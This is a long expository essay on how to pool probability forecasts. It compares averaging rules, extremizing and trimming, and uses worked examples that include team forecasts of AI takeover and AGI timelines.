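Neyman and Roughgarden connect the two averages to the two standard ways of scoring forecasts. For any forecast p, work out how much better its score will be if the event happens than if it doesn't. Under the Brier score the difference is

p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

which rises in a straight line with the probability. Under the log score it is

ln p − ln(1 − p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

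which is the log-odds. Neyman and Roughgarden's method is to average this difference over the forecasters and find the forecast that has the average difference. For the Brier score that is the mean of probabilities, and for the log score it is the geometric mean of odds.

One argument for averaging is that the combined forecast is guaranteed to score better than the expected score of a forecast picked at random, whether or not the event happens. Suppose you have forecasts of 10% and 50%, know nothing about the subject, and pick one at random. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, you would expect 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Averaging the probabilities gives 30%, which scores 0.49 or 0.09, better by 0.04 either way. Under the log score, where lower is also better, a random pick gives you 1.50 or 0.40 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a forecast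 of 25%, which scores 1.39 or 0.29.

| Your forecast | Brier gain if it happens | Brier gain if not | Log gain if it happens | Log gain if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.033 | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 30% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.043 |

Each average gives the same gain under its own score whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast has a larger guaranteed gain. To guarantee a larger Brier gain than the 30% forecast, another forecast would have to score better than it in both cases. Someone who believed 30% would then do better by stating the other number, which can't happen because the Brier score is proper. The same reasoning works for any proper scoring rule on a yes-or-no question, with any weights on the forecasters. The gain is positive unless all the forecasters with nonzero weight agree.

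The guarantee is only relative to picking a forecaster at random, so if both forecasters are badly wrong, the pooled forecast will be too.

Neyman and Roughgarden see the choice of a scoring rule as a value judgement. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are very different under the log score but nearly the same under the Brier score. They suggest making the same judgement when choosing how to pool forecasts. In their example, a meteorologist has to advise the governor of Florida on an evacuation, using three equally trusted models that put the chance of a direct hit on Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds gives 31%, so the choice hardly matters here. It matters a great deal when some forecasters give a catastrophe a 1% chance and others give it one in a million.

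### When one of several models is right

The mean of probabilities is exactly right when each forecast assumes a different state of affairs and exactly one of those states is true. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could be the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the answer is yes with probability 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and the person asking is equally likely to mean either, the probability of yes is 55%. This follows from the ordinary rules of probability:

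P(yes) = P(case 1) × P(yes in case 1) + P(case 2) × P(yes in case 2)

When the cases are not equally likely, the mean should weight each by its probability. Sevilla, who accepts the mean for this purpose, gives the example of someone who estimates AI timelines first assuming that AGI will come from systems like today's, and then assuming that it will come from emulated minds. Suppose the chance of AGI by some date is 60% on the first assumption and 10% on the second, and the assumptions have probabilities of 70% and 30%. The overall chance is then 45%. A geometric mean of odds with the same weights would incorrectly give 41%.

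The same calculation applies to people if you believe that one forecaster has taken all the available evidence into account and the others add nothing, but you can't tell which forecaster that is even after seeing their numbers. Few teams fit that description. A good forecaster has usually considered several models and given a single figure that allows for all of them, so a team's forecasts overlap and don't each describe a separate possible world.

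After a long exchange of arguments, the two camps in FRI's collaboration on AI risk still disagreed about how the world works. The sceptics' forecast was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%, which have a mean of 10% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.7%. Someone should use the 10% if they think one camp is right but have no idea which. Someone who thinks both camps are looking at the same evidence and making errors in opposite directions has a reason to prefer something nearer 1.7%. Choosing between these figures, which differ sixfold, requires a judgement about the camps that can't be made mathematically.

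### Yearly risks and longer periods

Forecasters often give a risk per year when the decision is about a decade or more. If the risk is p every year, the risk over ten years is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. If one forecaster says 1% a year and another says 10%, their ten-year risks are 9.6% and 65.1%.

| Rule | Pool the yearly risks, then convert | Convert to ten years, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 43.2% | 37.3% |
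| Geometric mean of odds | 28.1% | 30.8% |

Neither average gives a consistent answer, and the mean is further off. Mennen attributes this to the conversion, which is wrong for a group that doesn't know the true yearly risk, because each year without the event is evidence for the lower forecast. If the two forecasts are equally likely to be right, the risk is 5.5% in the first year and falls to 3.7% by the tenth if the event hasn't happened. The correct ten-year figure is then 37.3%, the mean of the two converted forecasts. Converting the pooled 5.5% treats the risk as 5.5% every year and so ignores the evidence from years without the event.

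Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities that the event *won't* happen gives consistent results. The pooled probability of the event is 5.6% a year and 43.8% over ten years, whether you pool the forecasts before or after converting them to ten-year probabilities. But this is the unscaled geometric mean of probabilities, so it brings back the problem of giving a different answer if you swap "yes" and "no". It is more practical to ask the forecasters about the period that the decision depends on and pool those answers directly.

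### Which assumptions make each rule exact

Tammet and colleagues instead start with a model of how the forecasts and the outcome arise, derive the correct probability from it, and check which rule gives that probability. They consider two sources and yes-or-no questions. In the table, a prior is the probability that both sources assigned before seeing their evidence.

| Situation | Exact rule | Example |
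|---|---|---|
| Each forecast applies in a different case, and only one case is true | Mean of probabilities, weighted by the chance of each case | 30% and 80% give 55% |
| Calibrated forecasts from independent evidence, with a prior of 50% | Multiply the odds | 80% and 80% give 94% |
| The same, with a different prior | Multiply the odds and divide by the prior odds | 25% and 25%, with a prior of 10%, give 50% |
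| Independent evidence and a prior of 50%, but both sources report log-odds twice as large as they should be | Geometric mean of odds | 94% and 94% give 94% |

"Independent" here means independent once you know whether the event happens. The example with two forecasts of 25% comes from Mennen, who adds that with a prior of 50% the correct answer would be 10%. Both averages would give 25% with either prior. When forecasters hold separate evidence, you have to know their prior as well as their forecasts.

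The last row is a rather odd defence of the geometric mean of odds. Each source has independent evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1 but reports 16 to 1. The correct combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, which is also the geometric mean of the two reports. The geometric mean doesn't add up independent evidence, but here the sources' overconfidence exactly offsets that error. The geometric mean is also exact when both sources repeat the same evidence, but then their forecasts are identical and any average gives the same result.

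Tammet and colleagues also simulated how much worse forecasts score when they are combined with the wrong rule. The figures below are the increase in the log score per question, in bits, where one bit is 0.69 on the natural-log scale.

| True situation | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different cases, one true | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
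| Independent evidence, doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

In all three situations, the two averages are much closer to each other than either is to multiplication. For forecasts like these, knowing whether the forecasters have independent evidence matters more than choosing the right average. However, the simulated evidence was only moderately strong. In the second situation, all the forecasts lay between 5% and 95%, and the two averages differ most outside that range.

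The members of a small team who have read the same reports and talked them over share most of their evidence but judge it differently, which none of these situations quite describes. One commenter on Mennen's post modeled this by assuming that everyone starts from the correct log-odds and adds their own random error. Suppose the correct probability is 5% and two forecasters are off by 1.5 in log-odds in opposite directions, so they say 1.2% and 19.1%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 5%, and the mean of their probabilities gives 10%. With many forecasters, the errors in log-odds cancel out, but the mean of probabilities stays too high.

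Mennen pointed out that this doesn't make the geometric mean exactly right for a small group, because even a single noisy forecast needs correcting for its noise, and averaging one forecast leaves it unchanged. Still, the model gives the best theoretical reason for such a team to average odds, if its members' errors are about as large in one direction as in the other on the log-odds scale. If the members all lean the same way, perhaps because they joined through the same social circle, neither average would remove their shared error.

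## When a pooled forecast should be made more extreme

An average of several forecasts always lies between the lowest and the highest, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one toss and forecast the chance that the next toss will land heads. Someone who has seen h heads in n tosses should say (h + 1)/(n + 2), so an expert whose toss landed heads says 2/3. Suppose both experts say 2/3.

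If both forecasters watched the same toss, they have seen only one head between them, and the right answer is still 2/3. If they watched different tosses, they have seen two heads in two tosses, and the right answer is 3/4. Averaging works when forecasters share their evidence, but separate pieces of evidence have to be combined. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can get both right.

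Even knowing that the evidence is separate doesn't settle the answer. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) give a similar example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is two-headed. A forecaster who sees it land heads once should again say 2/3. But if the two forecasters saw heads on separate tosses, the pooled forecast should be 4/5, because each head doubles the odds.

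When two experts both report 2/3, the right extremizing factor in log-odds is 1 if they saw the same toss, about 1.6 if they saw separate tosses of the coin with unknown bias, and 2 if they saw separate tosses of the coin from the basket. The gap between the two coins widens with more experts. If eight experts each see a separate head, all eight report 2/3, but the right answer is 90% for the coin with unknown bias and 99.6% for the coin from the basket.

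### The partial-information model

Satopää and colleagues built a general model of this problem. They imagine a large pool of small pieces of information, some pointing towards the event and some against it. The event happens if all the pieces add up to a positive total. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and reports the correct probability given that sum, so forecasters disagree only because they used different information.

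How much to extremize depends on how much of the pool of information each forecaster has used and how much of that information they share. The table gives the extremizing factor from the paper's formula for eight forecasters who have each used a tenth of the pool. The factor multiplies forecasts on the probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution and behaves much like log-odds.

| Share of one member's information that another member also has | Factor | A pooled forecast of 70% becomes |
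|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.28 | 96% |
| 50% | 1.86 | 84% |
| 80% | 1.23 | 74% |
| 90% | 1.10 | 72% |
| 100% | 1 | 70% |

Most of the adjustment is gone by the time the forecasters' information overlaps by 80%. Satopää and colleagues conclude that people who work closely together can simply average their forecasts, but that the average should be made much more extreme when the forecasters study different sources.

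They also report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. They attribute this to superforecasters knowing a lot and working in groups, so that each person's forecast already contains most of what the others know. This fits the model, but the paper gives no figures for it, and its own test is less clear. On 123 questions answered by 44 superforecasters, a rule that estimated how much information the forecasters shared, and extremized accordingly, had a Brier score of 0.123, against 0.128 for averaging log-odds and 0.132 for averaging probabilities. Some extremizing still helped a little. But each question had at least 17 forecasters, and superforecaster teams had only twelve members, so the forecasters on a question can't all have been on the same team.

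### Why averages tend to be too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two explanations in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. One is that the probability scale stops at 0% and 100%. If the evidence justifies 98%, a forecast can be at most two points too high but can easily be twenty points too low. Random errors therefore pull the mean of probabilities towards 50%.

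This explanation doesn't apply to the median or, arguably, to the geometric mean of odds. In the earlier example, where the correct probability was 5%, only the mean of probabilities was too high, at 10%. Multiplying its log-odds by 1.35 would lower it to 5%, but the same factor would lower the geometric mean of odds, which was already correct, to 1.8%. Someone who already uses the geometric mean of odds, as Samotsvety does, doesn't need to correct for this.

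The other explanation is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. People who know they are missing something sensibly stay near their starting point, so the average of their forecasts is cautious too. In an example from Baron and colleagues, everyone says 60%, but each is using different information. Someone who had all of that information could be much more confident. If five such forecasters started from 50% and had independent evidence, the combined forecast would be 88%. This is a reason to extremize whichever average the group uses, but only if the members have different information.

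Forecasters may also have a simpler bias. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, cite evidence that people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events and underestimate the chance of very likely ones. Extremizing can correct an error that everyone makes in the same direction, which averaging can't, even if the forecasters share all their evidence. But you need a record of their past forecasts to know whether they have this bias.

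### A factor for when the overlap is unknown

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) look for a pooling rule that does reasonably well however the experts' evidence overlaps. They imagine an adversary who knows the rule and chooses the evidence to make it perform as badly as possible. Someone who knew everything the experts knew would have a smaller expected squared error than someone who knew only the prior. A rule's performance is the fraction of that improvement it achieves.

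Without any restriction, the adversary can make every rule useless. Suppose two experts each see the flip of a different fair coin, and the event happens if the coins land on different sides. Each expert says 50% whatever they see, so no formula can recover the answer from their forecasts, even though their observations together determine it.

Neyman and Roughgarden therefore require the experts' signals to be substitutes, so that an extra signal is worth less to someone who already has others. Under the simplest version of this condition, no rule for combining k experts' forecasts can guarantee more than 1/k of the possible improvement, which is what you get by picking an expert at random. They therefore use a stronger condition called projective substitutes. It requires that if one group of experts predicts what any other group believes, and both groups then learn one more expert's signal,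 the first group's predictions are at least as accurate as before.

| Experts | Random expert | Mean of forecasts | Upper limit for any rule that doesn't use the prior | Mean extremized away from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 27% | 31% |

These are the guaranteed fractions of the possible improvement, except in the fourth column, which shows the limit for methods that don't use the prior. Plain averaging comes close to that limit. Extremizing exceeds it, but only because it uses the prior.

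The factor depends on the number of experts n:

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

This gives 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.6 for eight. For large n, the square root is close to √3 × n, so d approaches √3, about 1.73. The proof gives a guarantee for every factor, and this formula gives the factor with the largest guarantee.

The factor has to stay below 2 because the experts may all have seen the same signal, in which case their average is already right. Doubling its distance from the prior would then produce an error as large as the prior's, in the opposite direction, and all the improvement would be lost. If the experts saw separate signals that simply add up, the right factor would be n. The formula is a compromise between these cases, and it stays near the low end because overshooting can cause large errors.

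Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no method has a better guarantee with two experts. They have not ruled out a better guarantee for larger groups.

The theorem covers estimates of any number under squared error, so it applies to the mean of probabilities and the Brier score. It doesn't cover log-odds, although some forecasters have applied the factor to them. Even on the probability scale, the formula can give impossible results. With a prior of 20% and eight forecasts that average 75%, a factor of 1.6 gives 108%. The guarantee is also designed for an aggregator who doesn't know how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Knowing that a team shares most of its evidence is a good reason to use a smaller factor.

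### When the answer is closer to the base rate

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain extremizing as a correction for double counting. Each expert combines the base rate with their own evidence. Averaging the forecasts then gives the base rate too much weight, because every expert has already included it. For the coin of unknown bias, when k experts have each seen n separate tosses, the exact correction is

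pooled probability = p₀ + m(p̄ − p₀), with m = k(n + 2)/(kn + 2)

where p₀ is the starting probability of 50% and p̄ is the mean of the forecasts. With two experts and one toss each, m is 1.5, which moves 2/3 to 3/4. With 98 tosses each, m is only 1.01. The mean was almost exactly right in the earlier example with 98 tosses each because the base rate had hardly any weight left in either forecast.

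Experts can also double-count evidence they share. Suppose two experts each see two tosses of this coin. Two heads justify a forecast of 75%, and one head justifies 50%.

| Forecasts | Mean | Right answer if all four tosses are separate | Right answer if the experts share one toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 83.3% | 80% |
| 75% and 50% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 60% |

In the bottom row, the expert at 75% saw two heads, so the shared toss must have been a head and the other expert's private toss must have been a tail. Together they saw two heads and one tail, which justifies a forecast of 60%. The mean of 62.5% is too high because it counts the shared head twice, so it should be moved towards the base rate of 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this anti-extremizing.

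They find that anti-extremizing is right for a wider range of forecasts as experts share more of their evidence. In a version of the model with normally distributed evidence, it can be right even when the experts share nothing. But they tested their methods on machine-learning predictions of loan defaults and faulty used cars, so the case for using them with small teams of people is still theoretical. You also have to know which evidence the experts share. In the table, the pooled forecast for a team that says 75% and 50% should go up to 66.7% or down to 60%, depending on that evidence.

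### Choosing the reference point

Lichtendahl and colleagues measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix on roughly 10% of days, so they count a 40% forecast of rain there as more extreme than a 30% forecast. The 30% forecast would be more extreme if they measured from 50%.

This matters a lot for rare events. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive for someone who has the disease as for someone who doesn't. After one positive test, the probability of disease is about 1%. Suppose two doctors each see a different positive test, the tests are independent, and both doctors say 1%. The right answer is about 9%. Extremizing away from 50% with a factor of 2 gives 0.01%, so two positive tests would make the patient seem less likely to be ill than someone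 who hadn't been tested. Extremizing away from the base rate with the same factor gives 9%.

| Pooled forecast | Base rate | Factor of 2 away from 50% | Factor of 2 away from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 30% | 10% | 16% | 62% |
| 60% | 70% | 69% | 49% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.3% | 2.4% |

The two methods move the forecast in opposite directions whenever it lies between the base rate and 50%. In the third row, the forecasters started at 70% and their evidence brought them down to 60%. Extremizing from 50% treats the 60% forecast as evidence *for* the event. Peker and Wilkening warn that in this case a majority can lean the wrong way because everyone started from the same misleading prior.

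They suggest estimating the prior by also asking each forecaster to predict the others' average forecast. In their model, someone with no evidence of their own expects that average to equal the prior. Someone with favourable evidence expects it to be above the prior, but below their own forecast. If you plot people's predictions of the others' average against their own forecasts and fit a line, the prior is the point on the line where the two are equal. For example, if the line is 21% plus 0.3 times a person's own forecast, the prior is 30%.

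Peker and Wilkening tested this on quiz-like tasks with around 80 to 100 people each. A line fitted to eight people would be much less reliable. It also wouldn't work well for people who have already discussed the question, because their guesses would mostly reflect what they had heard from the others.

### A team that has read the same report

Samotsvety's members discussed the same report on AI risk for weeks before making the forecasts behind the 25% chance of an AI takeover, though some had expertise in AI that the others lacked. If 80% to 90% of their information overlapped, and each person had the small amount of information assumed above, the partial-information model would lower the 25% to between 20% and 23%. But the model assumes a starting point of 50%, which is a strange choice for an AI takeover.

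People who read the same report may still use different information. Satopää and colleagues note that two people can read the same articles and rely on different parts of them. In their model, members who used identical information could not produce forecasts ranging from 3% to 91.5%, so such a wide range would suggest that the members' information overlapped little and that the pooled forecast should be made much more extreme.

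But that conclusion assumes that everyone is perfectly calibrated and started from the same prior. If people have read the same argument and some find it much more convincing than others, their disagreement isn't a sign that they hold different evidence that a formula could combine. Discussion can partly test for this, because people who disagree because they know different facts should move closer together once they share them. FRI's two camps on AI risk stayed far apart after discussion, which suggests that missing facts weren't the main cause. The same is probably true of much of the disagreement within Samotsvety, and if so, the argument for extremizing is weak.

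The choice of reference point could still change the result more than the overlap does. With the factor of 1.6 for eight forecasters, extremizing the 25% forecast away from 50% lowers it to 15%, while extremizing it away from an illustrative base rate of 5% raises it to 50%. As with AGI, there is no obvious base rate to settle which reference point to use.

For a team like this, the right starting point for extremizing would be the forecast of someone who had read the report and followed the discussion but had no private evidence, because that person's prior would already include the shared material. If the discussion had brought out nearly everything the members knew, the best estimate of that person's forecast would be the team's own pooled forecast. Extremizing would then change nothing, whatever factor the team used, because the pooled forecast would already equal the starting point.

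A team whose members all have the same evidence might still be systematically too cautious, which would justify extremizing its pooled forecast. The best evidence of such caution would be the team's own forecasts on resolved questions. An extremizing factor fitted to a tournament or to Metaculus reflects how cautious those forecasters were and how much evidence they shared, and both are likely to be different in a group of eight or eleven people who have spent weeks discussing one report.

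## What dropping the highest and lowest forecasts corrects, and what it discards

Trimming removes some forecasts before the averaging, while extremizing adjusts the pooled forecast afterward. The main purpose of trimming is to protect the result against mistakes. People mistype numbers, misread questions, or write 1% without thinking much about whether they mean 1% or 2%. Careless answers near 0% and 100% distort an average of log-odds especially badly, because going from 2% to 1% changes the log-odds about as much as going from 50% to 33%.

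Suppose that one of Samotsvety's eight forecasters, who gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, had submitted the wrong number. They might have typed 0.2 into a form that expects percentages, or misread the question and given the probability that AGI will *not* arrive by 2030, which is 80%.

| What the forecaster at 20% enters | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Trimmed | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no mistake) | 30.5% | 30.0% | 30.4% | 30.5% |
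| 0.2% | 28.0% | 19.0% | 30.4% | 30.5% |
| 80% | 38.0% | 37.8% | 33.3% | 34.0% |

As in the earlier example of a very low forecast, the typing error doesn't affect the trimmed version. Trimming works less well against the misread question. It removes the 80%, but also the 23%, which is now the lowest forecast, and keeps the 40% that it would otherwise have dropped.

Even a team that doesn't trim has to do something about a forecast of exactly 0%. *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts* (Hickman and Jacobs, 2023), a software package from FRI, replaces each zero with the 5th percentile of the non-zero forecasts. If the person at 20% had said 0%, the package would use about 24% instead, and the pooled forecast would be 30.6%. That is sensible if the zero was a mistake. But if that person really thought AGI by 2030 was nearly impossible, the package would still give them a higher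 forecast than the colleague who said 23%.

### Between the average and the median

Trimming as many forecasts as possible leaves the median. The *comb_TA* function in the R package GeomComb sets the amount of trimming on a scale from 0, which gives the ordinary average, to 0.5, which gives the median. Dropping only the highest and lowest forecasts is 0.2 on that scale for a team of five and 0.01 for a crowd of 100.

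| Forecasters | Forecasts left after one cut at each end | Share removed | Cuts at each end needed to reach the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 40% | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 25% | 3 |
| 11 | 9 | 18% | 5 |
| 100 | 98 | 2% | 49 |

Samotsvety's method is therefore close to a median in a team of five and close to a full average in a crowd of 100. With three or four people, it keeps only the middle one or two forecasts.

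*Simple robust averages of forecasts* (Jose and Winkler, 2008) compared trimmed averages with plain ones on forecasts of quantities rather than probabilities. Trimming 10% to 30% of the forecasts made the average slightly more accurate and reduced the risk of large errors. More trimming helped when the forecasts varied more. Dropping the highest and lowest of eight forecasts removes 25% in total, or 12.5% at each end, and both figures are within that range. With five forecasts, it removes 20% at each end, which is still within the range, but 40% in total, which is well above it.

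Jose and Winkler also tested Winsorizing, which moves the extreme forecasts inwards instead of removing them. In Samotsvety's 2050 forecasts, the lowest two were 44% and 50%, and the highest two were 73% and 75%. Winsorizing one forecast at each end changes the 44% to 50% and the 75% to 73%. The geometric mean of odds is then 63.4%, compared with 63.0% untrimmed and 63.8% trimmed. Jose and Winkler recommended Winsorizing 15% to 45% of the forecasts. According to the manual page for *comb_WA*, a function in the R package ForecastComb, they preferred Winsorizing to trimming because it treats outliers less drastically, but the two methods differed little in accuracy.

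### Exterior and interior trimming

A different line of research uses trimming to correct overconfidence or underconfidence when people forecast a whole distribution, such as the chance that inflation will fall in each of several ranges. Suppose five economists each give a distribution for next year's inflation with a standard deviation of one percentage point, but centre their distributions on 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. The variance of the averaged distribution is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the centres, so the averaged distribution is wider than any of the five.

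| Economists kept | Centres | Standard deviation of the pooled distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% | 1.73 points |
| Without the outer two | 1%, 2%, 3% | 1.29 points |
| Without the middle one | 0%, 1%, 3%, 4% | 1.87 points |

In *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014) call removing the outer forecasts exterior trimming. They recommend it when the forecasters disagree so much that their average is underconfident, meaning wider than its errors justify. They recommend interior trimming, which removes the middle forecasts, when the forecasters are individually overconfident and mostly agree, because their average is then still too narrow.

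*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a general proof of the first problem. If forecasters are realistic on average about the size of their own errors, the average of their distributions is underconfident whenever they disagree. The error it implies exceeds its actual error by twice the average disagreement, because disagreement both widens the averaged distribution and reduces its actual error.

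Jose and colleagues tested both kinds of trimming on the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters and found that trimmed averages could beat the plain average. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) reports that exterior trimming helped with inflation forecasts, which were underconfident, while interior trimming helped with growth forecasts, which were overconfident. The right kind of trimming therefore differed between two questions in the same survey, so you need some record of past forecasts to know which to use.

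Individual forecasters can also be overconfident while their average is underconfident. *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts*, by the same three researchers, studied random forests, a machine-learning method that averages hundreds of simple models. Each model fits the quirks of its own data too closely, so the models' predictions scatter widely and their average becomes too cautious. Exterior trimming made the averages significantly more accurate on several known data sets.

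### How far this applies to a single probability

A forecast distribution for inflation has a centre and a width, and exterior trimming can reduce the width without moving the centre. A probability for a yes-or-no event is a single number with no separate width, and an underconfident one is too close to 50%. Removing the highest and lowest forecasts doesn't reliably move the combined probability away from 50%, and can move it closer.

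Correcting overconfidence in a single probability requires trimming only one side. Hickman and Jacobs include a rule that drops the lowest forecasts if the mean is below 50% and the highest if it is above. Dropping one of Samotsvety's eight forecasts this way would raise the mean for 2030 from 30.5% to 32.0% and lower the mean for 2050 from 62.5% to 60.7%. Dropping a forecast from the opposite side would make the mean more extreme. Hickman and Jacobs acknowledge that their rule goes against the usual advice to extremize, but recommend it for crowds that include some overconfident forecasters.

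Random errors pull the mean of probabilities towards 50%. Symmetric trimming can still reduce this pull, because it brings the mean closer to the median. Samotsvety's trimming has less of it to correct, since Samotsvety averages odds. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting, compared these rules on forecasts from its top three language models. The trimmed mean and the median both had a Brier score of 0.197, and the geometric mean of odds had 0.194. Two standard errors on these scores were about 0.024, so the comparison doesn't favour any of the rules.

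The research on distributions is more relevant to AI timelines, because the probabilities of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100 are points on a distribution of arrival dates. Jose and colleagues describe one version of exterior trimming that removes the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each point separately, as Samotsvety's recipe does when applied to each date. With the eight forecasts from January 2023, this raises the pooled chance of AGI arriving between 2030 and 2050 only from 33.0% to 33.4%. It also removes different people at each date. The person with the lowest forecast for 2030 gave 20% by that year and 50% by 2050, while the person with the lowest forecast for 2050 gave 23% and 44%. The other version ranks people by the mean of their whole distribution and drops the same people at every date, so the timeline at least comes from a fixed group of forecasters.

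### Samotsvety's AI forecasts without trimming

Samotsvety published only trimmed figures for its AI forecasts of September 2022, but it also gave the range of the eleven answers to each question. That is enough to put the two missing forecasts back. If T is the log-odds of the published figure, and a and b are the log-odds of the lowest and highest forecasts, then

untrimmed log-odds = (9T + a + b) / 11

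For an AI takeover by 2100, T is −1.10, a is −3.48 and b is 2.38. The result is −1.00, or 27%.

| Question | Range | Published, trimmed | Untrimmed, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover by 2100 | 3% to 91.5% | 25% | 27% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 4% to 98% | 38% | 42% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 45% to 99.5% | 81% | 84% |
| AGI within 20 years | 10% to 70% | 32% | 32% |
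| AGI by 2100 | 45% to 80% | 73% | 72% |

The untrimmed figures are approximate because Samotsvety rounded the numbers that go into them.

The differences are small despite the wide ranges because the two extreme forecasts partly cancel. On the log-odds scale, the midpoint between 3% and 91.5% is 37%. Adding that pair back pulls the trimmed figure of 25% towards 37%, but only slightly, because the pair has two elevenths of the weight. For AGI within 20 years, the midpoint between the extremes is 34%, so adding them back changes almost nothing. Trimming matters more when one extreme is much further from the pooled figure than the other, as 99.5% is compared with 45% in the forecasts for transformative AI.

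Trimming also didn't move these forecasts consistently toward or away from 50%. It lowered the pooled chance of a catastrophe from 42% to 38%, which is further from 50%, but moved the forecast for transformative AI closer to 50%. All of the changes are smaller than the gap between the full group's 25% for a takeover and the 14% from the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism.

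### When the outlier knows something

The main objection to trimming is that it removes people's forecasts for disagreeing with their colleagues', and disagreement isn't evidence that they are wrong. In the earlier virus example, trimming would remove the forecast of the one person who had looked up the genetic sequence and leave a forecast of one in 100 million. In the lottery example, which had the same ten forecasts, trimming would give the right answer.

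*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopaa and MacKay, 2024) builds on research showing that paying attention to contrarian minorities can improve pooled forecasts. Earlier methods found these minorities by asking forecasters about their own or other people's ability. The paper instead uses the skewness of the forecasts, or whether they extend further on one side than the other. Trimming removes the end of the longer tail first. However, this research concerns larger groups, and the skewness of eight forecasts can depend on one or two people.

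In Taylor and Taylor's study of COVID-19 deaths, trimming helped in some cases and hurt in others. They combined forecasts from up to 36 teams for the whole United States, the 50 states and the District of Columbia, looking one to four weeks ahead. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to whole distributions. The scores below are in deaths, and lower is better.

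| Rule | 22 states with the fewest deaths | 25 states in the middle | Four worst-hit states and the whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 129 | 758 | 7,988 |
| Drop 10% at each end | 117 | 693 | 8,309 |
| Drop 20% at each end | 98 | 660 | 8,365 |
| Drop 40% at each end | 92 | 658 | 8,492 |
| Median | 94 | 657 | 8,531 |

Trimming improved the forecasts for most states, and dropping the highest and lowest 20% gave most of the benefit. But it made the forecasts worse for the four worst-hit states and the country as a whole. The pooled forecasts for these five series were generally too low, so trimming probably removed some high forecasts that had brought the average closer to the true value. The five series are weak evidence about how often outliers are right, because they are few and the national total includes the other four.

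A defender of trimming can reply that a small team usually talks before it forecasts. Someone who knows an important fact can tell the others, and their forecasts should then move towards that person's. Anyone still far from the others after a good discussion is more likely to have made a mistake or to judge the evidence unusually. This reply only works if the others heard the outlier's reasons, and it is weaker for an expert whose judgement comes from experience that is hard to explain in a meeting.

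Trimming doesn't remove all of an outlier's influence either, because the result still depends on which side of the group the outlier is on, though not on how far out it is. If the person who gave 44% for AGI by 2050 had said 90%, the trimmed forecast would have risen from 63.8% to 67.9%. Trimming would have removed that person's number in both cases, but with the outlier at the high end, it would have kept a higher forecast that was originally dropped and dropped a lower one that was originally kept.

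Keeping an informed outlier in the average doesn't help much, because one forecast in eleven carries little weight. If the Samotsvety member who gave a takeover a 91.5% chance had good reasons that the others had missed, the 27% average that includes that forecast would be nearly as bad as the 25% average after trimming. The others would need to learn those reasons and change their own forecasts.

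A better approach is to ask the people with the highest and lowest forecasts to explain them before pooling. Someone who typed 0.2 instead of 20 can correct it, and someone who misread the question can answer again. If one of them knows a relevant fact, everyone can update on it. FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a more elaborate version of this idea. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 169 forecasters went through four stages over four months, with incentives to write persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

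Asking for reasons takes time, which Samotsvety's members didn't have in September 2022. It can also pressure outliers to move towards the middle just to avoid an argument. Collecting everyone's reasons in writing before sharing any forecasts would reduce that pressure. If people still disagree afterwards, trimming is much less likely to discard a fact that only one of them knew.

Past accuracy is another basis for leaving people out. Winkler and Lichtendahl (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, started with the nine methods in the best combination from the M4 competition, a large time-series forecasting contest. They used each method's record to remove those with low accuracy or highly correlated errors, then took a trimmed mean of the rest, which did almost as well as the original combination. Small teams already use past accuracy to choose their members, so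 a team that then trims discards forecasts from people it had good reason to trust.

### Why the rule should come before the forecasts

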